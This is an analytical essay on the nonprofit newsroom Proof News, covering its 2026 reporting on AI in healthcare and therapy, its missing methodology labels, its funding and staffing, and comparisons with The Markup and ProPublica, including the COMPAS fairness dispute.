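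Plevin's story could have made more use of published figures. She repeats a finding by Kaiser researchers that the software saved clinicians in Northern California more than 15,700 hours in a year. According to Kaiser Permanente's research division, 7,260 physicians there used it in about 2.6 million visits between October 2023 and December 2024. If the two figures cover roughly the same visits, the software saved an average of less than half a minute per visit, or about two hours a year for each doctor. Notes on an hour of therapy may take longer to write, but so small a saving would be a weak reason for a heavier caseload. The research division also found that the doctors who used the software were more likely to work in mental health and a few other fields. Psychiatrists do a different job from the therapists Plevin interviewed, but this finding complicates her headline's contrast between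 keen doctors and wary therapists. She quotes a Kaiser scientist's comment on the research but doesn't mention the finding.

Gilbertson relied more on documents for Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*, published that spring. A nurse practitioner had brought a pregnancy discrimination claim against her former employer, and her therapist agreed to testify for her. The employer's lawyers then got a court order for her records from Talkspace, an app on which people exchange messages with therapists, and obtained every message she had sent her therapist. Gilbertson used the court records and interviewed the therapist and one of the nurse's lawyers. She also read Talkspace's statements to investors, in which the company said it held 140 million messages and was using its data to train a "therapy companion" chatbot.

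One case is enough to show that this can happen, just as one leaked document was enough for Snowden, but it doesn't show how often, and Proof gives no count of similar court orders. The story also combines two largely separate risks. The transcript existed because Talkspace stores written messages, and the lawyers could have demanded it even if the company had never thought of building a chatbot. Proof printed the nurse's name and the subjects of her sessions although she had not answered its requests for comment, which was an awkward choice in a story about privacy, even with court records to draw on.

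### The missing labels

The 2024 stories about YouTube and voice cloning have ingredients labels, but the three 2026 stories about Moxi, Kaiser and the Talkspace transcripts do not. The 2026 stories also don't state a hypothesis or sample size, or offer data for readers to check. Proof News still promises on its *About* page to present its findings, process and limitations in a label. These three stories are a small part of Proof's output for the year, and others may have labels.

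Proof could reasonably say that interviews and documents suit some questions better than measurement does. In 2024 its reporters could question an AI model whenever they liked and record its answers. They cannot do that with a hospital's robot, and the companies that hold the data have little reason to share it, as Angwin had pointed out in 2018. The October 2026 story on AI screening of job applicants has the same difficulty, since applicants know little about how the software works and are waiting for a lawsuit to reveal more. Interviews can also show how useful a measurement is, since Diligent's 1.3 million completed tasks presumably include some deliveries of candy.

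This defence explains the lack of statistics but not the lack of labels, because a label does not need statistics. Proof could have published one with the Moxi story, stating that it quoted four nurses from two hospitals in one system, that nine of the 14 other hospitals it contacted did not reply, and that nurses who liked the robot may have had less reason to talk. A reader could piece together most of this from the story, but not the last point, which belongs under limitations. By Angwin's rule that three anecdotes are only a tip, the Kaiser story is a well-reported tip about caseloads.

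Some of the 2026 subjects do require numbers. In August, Proof reported on mothers in India who had to pass a face scan to receive food benefits. Five months earlier, Rizwan (2026) had investigated the same scans in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*. A mother who goes without food is harmed however rare her case is, but anyone deciding whether to repair or scrap the system needs to know how often the scans fail and for whom.

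Proof's September story on Seattle is closer to its earlier work. When the city hired Talkspace to offer therapy to young people, its announcement, *Seattle Expands Youth Mental Health Supports with Launch of Talkspace Virtual Therapy*, promised access for more than 55,000 of them. Proof used the company's own data to report that Talkspace had served few while taking in millions. As with the chatbot companies' election promises in 2024, Proof checked a public commitment against evidence that could have shown the company had kept it.

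Proof has kept part of its method. Its reporters still look for documents and put their findings to the companies concerned, as good reporters do elsewhere, but the three stories without labels lack the feature that was supposed to set Proof apart. Proof and its partners have meanwhile begun measuring how far people trust its text and video stories. By November 2026 the page for Proof News' *Do You Want AI Listening to Your Therapy Sessions?*, a short introduction to the Kaiser story, linked to that work and to research by journalists which found that people reported more trust in news videos that identified their sources. If that result holds up, it is a good reason to bring back the label.

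## Money, staff and control at Proof News, The Markup and ProPublica

Measurement is expensive because it requires building software, collecting data and checking the analysis. Proof has far less money for this work than ProPublica and The Markup, where Angwin developed her method. Since early 2026, she and Proof's data specialist have also had jobs at Harvard.

### A project of Aspiration

Proof News is a project of Aspiration, a San Francisco charity that supports work on technology and digital rights. Proof is not a registered charity itself, so Aspiration acts as its fiscal sponsor, which makes Aspiration the legal recipient of tax-deductible gifts to Proof. Proof prints Aspiration's tax number on its appeal to donors. Demand for fiscal sponsors has surged since 2020, according to LION Publishers' *Here are 9 organizations that will fiscally sponsor news businesses*.

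Fiscal sponsorship usually takes one of two forms. In the fuller form, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which employs the staff, signs the contracts and is liable if the project is sued. In the looser form, the project is its own company and receives grants through the sponsor. Aspiration offers its projects payroll, benefits, contract management, bank accounts and monthly financial reports, which sounds like the fuller form. If Proof has that kind of agreement, Aspiration would be legally responsible for what Proof publishes, and Angwin's control would depend partly on Aspiration's consent.

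The arrangement also makes Proof's finances hard to see. American charities file public tax returns every year, but a sponsor files one return for everything it runs. New Venture Fund's *Fiscal Sponsorship in Action Over the Last Year* (2024) describes a sponsor that files a single annual return for scores of projects. NonprofitScan lists Aspiration's 2023 revenue as $9.3 million and its expenses as $7.8 million, but those totals cover all its projects. No separate budget for Proof appears to be public, so the best evidence comes from its donors.

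### Six donors and about $800,000

Proof News thanks six organisations on its *Donors* page: the Internet Society Foundation, Omidyar Network's Responsible Technology Initiative, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Surdna Foundation, the search company DuckDuckGo and the International Center for Journalists. The page doesn't give the amounts or dates of their donations. Proof promises to name every donor who gives $5,000 or more in a year.

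Four of the amounts appear in other sources. The Internet Society Foundation gave $380,136 to "Aspiration in partnership with Proof" for January 2024 to March 2025. The Sloan Foundation gave $246,234 in 2023, with Angwin as the named investigator. DuckDuckGo's donation list, *Advancing Privacy*, shows $25,000 for Proof in 2024 and nothing in 2025.

Omidyar Network lists the fourth grant, $150,000 for Aspiration on 17 November 2023, without mentioning Proof, but Grantable, a database compiled from tax filings, gives its purpose as support for Proof News. Grantable also lists $190,068 from the Internet Society Foundation in 2023. That is exactly half the foundation's grant, so it is almost certainly an instalment and not extra money.

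The four grants total $801,370, and the two largest make up 78% of that. Proof's income in its first year or so was at least this much, since the total leaves out Surdna, the International Center for Journalists and all small gifts. Divided among six people for one year, the total would be about $134,000 each, which would have to cover lawyers, software and travel as well as salaries.

### What the donor policy can and cannot prevent

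Proof follows the editorial independence standards of the Institute for Nonprofit News, an association of nonprofit newsrooms. Donors may pay for coverage of a particular topic, but they cannot review or influence what Proof writes about it. ProPublica's *Gift Acceptance Practices* sets similar rules and the same $5,000 threshold for disclosure. ProPublica refuses all government money, while Proof says it may accept funds from standard government programmes for nonprofits or similar businesses.

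There is some evidence that the separation works at Proof. Less than a month after approving Proof's grant, Omidyar Network approved $250,000 for EleutherAI. The following July, Proof reported that EleutherAI had built a dataset from YouTubers' subtitles without asking them. Proof was willing to publish an unflattering story about a group that shared its donor, but one case can't show how it would treat a donor itself.

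No such policy can stop donors from choosing which subjects to support. The Sloan grant paid Proof to investigate AI chatbots "for accuracy and bias" and to present the results in YouTube and TikTok videos. It came from a programme that, according to the Sloan Foundation's *YouTube & TikTok*, tries to improve science content on those platforms. Angwin had her own reasons for wanting to do both, so there is no sign that Sloan talked her into them. But a small newsroom with several good ideas will probably start with one that somebody has agreed to pay for. Proof also planned to cover climate change, but none of the four grants with known amounts came from a funder or programme devoted to that. This may partly explain why Proof stayed so close to technology, although Angwin's and her colleagues' experience would explain it just as well.

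DuckDuckGo is a more awkward donor, because it competes with Google, whose Gemini model was among the least reliable in Proof's election test. The gift was small, and Proof published the ratings, so sceptics can check them. Still, Angwin once had a stricter rule, telling Schmidt in 2018 that The Markup would not take corporate money. DuckDuckGo lists a gift to The Markup every year from 2020 to 2025, totalling $445,000, and the first $50,000 came while Angwin was editor-in-chief. Either The Markup dropped the rule or it did not count donations like these.

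Proof's "executive leadership" decides whether a gift creates a conflict of interest. This presumably means Angwin, and Proof has no board of its own to oversee her. The policy covers only donors, so it leaves out Proof's link to the AI Now Institute, which is also a project of Aspiration. In 2023 and 2024 several foundations gave Aspiration money for AI Now, which the MacArthur Foundation describes as doing both research and advocacy on AI. Nothing suggests that AI Now has influenced Proof's stories, but readers would want to know about the link if Proof quoted AI Now's researchers.

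### From six people to four

Proof's original staff of six were Angwin, data editor Rina Palta (who had come from The Markup), two reporters, an executive producer and a chief operating officer. By 2026 its team page listed four people: Angwin, Gilbertson, Palta and Lauren Feeney, an executive producer who oversees video and previously ran video at The Intercept.

Angwin explained the main changes on 14 February 2026 in *Rethinking the News*. She was starting a project on independent media at Harvard Kennedy School's Shorenstein Center. The project would study who watches what now that many Americans get their news from people who don't call themselves journalists. Palta, by then Proof's managing director, would join her there as a senior data scientist. Gilbertson would become managing editor and lead a year of reporting on AI's effects on workers.

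Angwin and Palta both still work at Proof. Angwin is its executive director and wrote an introduction to its reporting on hotel housekeepers that May. Palta is editor-at-large and works on data journalism and special projects. But Angwin also writes for The New York Times and had a book to finish. Gilbertson is the only editor on the team page with no other job listed. The page doesn't list Rebecca Plevin, who wrote the housekeeper story and the one about Kaiser's therapists, or Varsha Bansal, who wrote about the hospital robot. Proof seems to rely heavily on outside reporters. It also has much less of Palta's time than before, which could help explain why the three 2026 stories examined earlier had no statistics of their own.

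Proof also has two advisory board members. Evelyn Larrubia edits business and technology investigations at The Washington Post, and Aaron Sankin is data editor at The Marshall Project, which covers criminal justice. Both used to work at The Markup, as did everyone on Proof's staff except Feeney. The advisers should be good at spotting a weak analysis, but they may share Angwin's assumptions. An advisory board also normally has no power to overrule or dismiss an editor.

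It is unclear how much Proof published in 2025. The Proof News about page gives no reason for the relaunch and does not describe the year before it. The Internet Society Foundation's grant ended in March 2025, and in her February letter Angwin apologised for long gaps between newsletters, which she blamed on the book and the Harvard project. She did not say that a shortage of money or of her own time led to the relaunch, though either is a plausible reason.

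### Three newsrooms compared

The Markup began with far more money. Craig Newmark gave $20 million, the Knight Foundation $2 million and other journalism funders $1 million. Angwin expected this to last about four years. Sue Gardner planned to spend the first two years looking for a lasting source of income, as she had done at the Wikimedia Foundation, where that source turned out to be a large number of small donations.

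The Markup outlasted its $23 million in founding money but did not stay independent. In 2024 it became part of CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California. It kept its name, and DuckDuckGo gave it $20,000 in 2025, but its costs are now part of the larger organisation's.

ProPublica has attracted many small donors. It started with a promise of about $10 million a year from Herbert and Marion Sandler, who had made their fortune in banking. ProPublica's *Annual Report 2025* gives preliminary, unaudited figures of $70.5 million in revenue and $51.3 million in expenses. At that rate, ProPublica spent the equivalent of Proof's entire $801,370 in less than six days, on average. More than 80,000 people and organisations gave money, and individuals who gave less than $10,000 contributed a total of $16.5 million. ProPublica also had $70.9 million in reserve.

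| | Proof News | The Markup | ProPublica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding money | At least $801,370 in early grants | $23 million, of which $20 million from Newmark | About $10 million a year from the Sandlers |
| Latest budget | Not public | No separate figure since it joined CalMatters | $51.3 million spent in 2025 |
| Staff | Four listed in 2026, two of them with jobs at Harvard | Almost 30 in early 2024 | More than 180 editorial staff |
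| Who controls the editor | Angwin, with Aspiration as legal sponsor | CalMatters | A board of 15 |
| Subjects | Social impacts of AI | Effects of technology on society | Abuses of power of any kind |
| Distribution | Website, newsletter, short videos, online creators, partner newsrooms | Website, free republication, partners | Website, free republication, 74 partners in 2025, video |
| Methods and data | Ingredients label, with ratings or a search tool for some 2024 stories | Long methodologies with data and code | Methodologies and data for some investigations |

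Money matters especially for journalism that accuses companies of wrongdoing. Angwin told Nieman Lab that Proof would differ from a think tank by being adversarial, "which means you need lawyers and liability insurance". In 2025 ProPublica spent $1.6 million on insurance, lawyers, accountants and banking, about twice the total of Proof's known grants. Proof's sponsor, Aspiration, may spare it some of these costs, but a sponsor with many other projects also has more to lose from a lawsuit.

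The three newsrooms also protect their editors differently. According to ProPublica's *Officers*, president Robin Sparkman runs fundraising, finance, legal affairs and human resources, while editor in chief Stephen Engelberg is in charge of the journalism. The board oversees both. Board members and related grants supplied $8.3 million of ProPublica's 2025 revenue, so some of the people who supervise the editor are also donors. ProPublica says that board members, like other donors, do not see stories before publication.

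The Markup at first had a chief executive above the editor and no board, which allowed Gardner to fire Angwin. Proof avoids this problem by putting Angwin in charge of everything, but a reporter who thought she was wrong to kill a story or accept a gift could appeal only to her or perhaps to Aspiration. This matters less in a newsroom of four, where people can easily argue with each other, than it would in one of thirty.

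Proof has no obvious advantage in distribution either. Angwin wanted to make serious videos for TikTok and YouTube and, more unusually, to give online creators data for their own videos. But ProPublica made roughly 100 videos in 2025 and had 35.4 million video views, and other publications reprinted its articles 3,236 times. Proof can still reach a large audience through a partner, as it did when Wired published the YouTube investigation.

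### From "Machine Bias" to the ingredients label

Proof inherited most of its method from The Markup and ProPublica. The best-known example from ProPublica is "Machine Bias" (2016), by Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner. They studied COMPAS, software from Northpointe that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

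The software made different mistakes about Black and white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure of fairness. Of the defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of the Black ones and 59% of the white ones went on to reoffend, so a score meant roughly the same thing whatever the person's race. Both sides had their figures right. Researchers including Jon Kleinberg and Alexandra Chouldechova then proved that, unless a score predicts perfectly, it generally cannot satisfy both ideas of fairness if the two groups reoffend at different rates. Chouldechova's version follows from an equation that holds for any group:

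*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *M*)

Here *F* is the share of non-reoffenders whom the software rated risky, and *p* is the share of the group who reoffended. *V*, Northpointe's measure, is the share of people rated risky who reoffended. *M* is the share of reoffenders whom the software missed. In ProPublica's data, *p* was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first term was 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. Even if *V* and *M* had been identical for both groups, *F* would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, compared with the actual ratio of 1.9.

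Much of the gap therefore comes from the difference in reoffending rates and would appear with any imperfect score that treated *V* and *M* equally. It still harms someone who stays in jail because of a false alarm. The reoffending rates may also be misleading, because they count new charges and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. A judge can use Northpointe's measure to understand what a score means, and a defendant can use ProPublica's to see the risk of getting a wrong one.

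ProPublica had published its data and a long account of its methods, so critics could redo its calculations. Researchers still use the data. The Markup made this standard practice. Talking Biz News quoted Angwin's description of "The Markup Method", which promises readers the data, the code and a detailed methodology. The method is close to the procedure she later set out for Proof.

Gilbertson and Sankin used this method at The Markup in a 2021 investigation with Mattu and Dhruv Mehrotra of the technology site Gizmodo. The team found 5.9 million crime predictions by the company PredPol on an unsecured server and compared them with census data for 38 cities and counties. The software disproportionately directed police to poorer neighbourhoods and those with more Black and Latino residents. PredPol objected that its software used crimes that victims had reported. As with "Machine Bias", unequal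 predictions can result from biased software, unequal crime or unequal reporting. The Markup published its methodology separately. The reporters could not establish how much the predictions had changed what officers did.

Angwin had used hypotheses, outside review and open data for years before she founded Proof. With its label, Proof began putting the hypothesis and the limitations next to the story, where people who would never open a methodology might read them. A label would have been useful for "Machine Bias". ProPublica's methodology reported the 63% and 59% that Northpointe later relied on, but a label could have shown ordinary readers that the finding of bias depended on which errors they cared about most. The label cannot replace the methodology, because Northpointe needed the data to make its case and a box with five entries could not have provided it.
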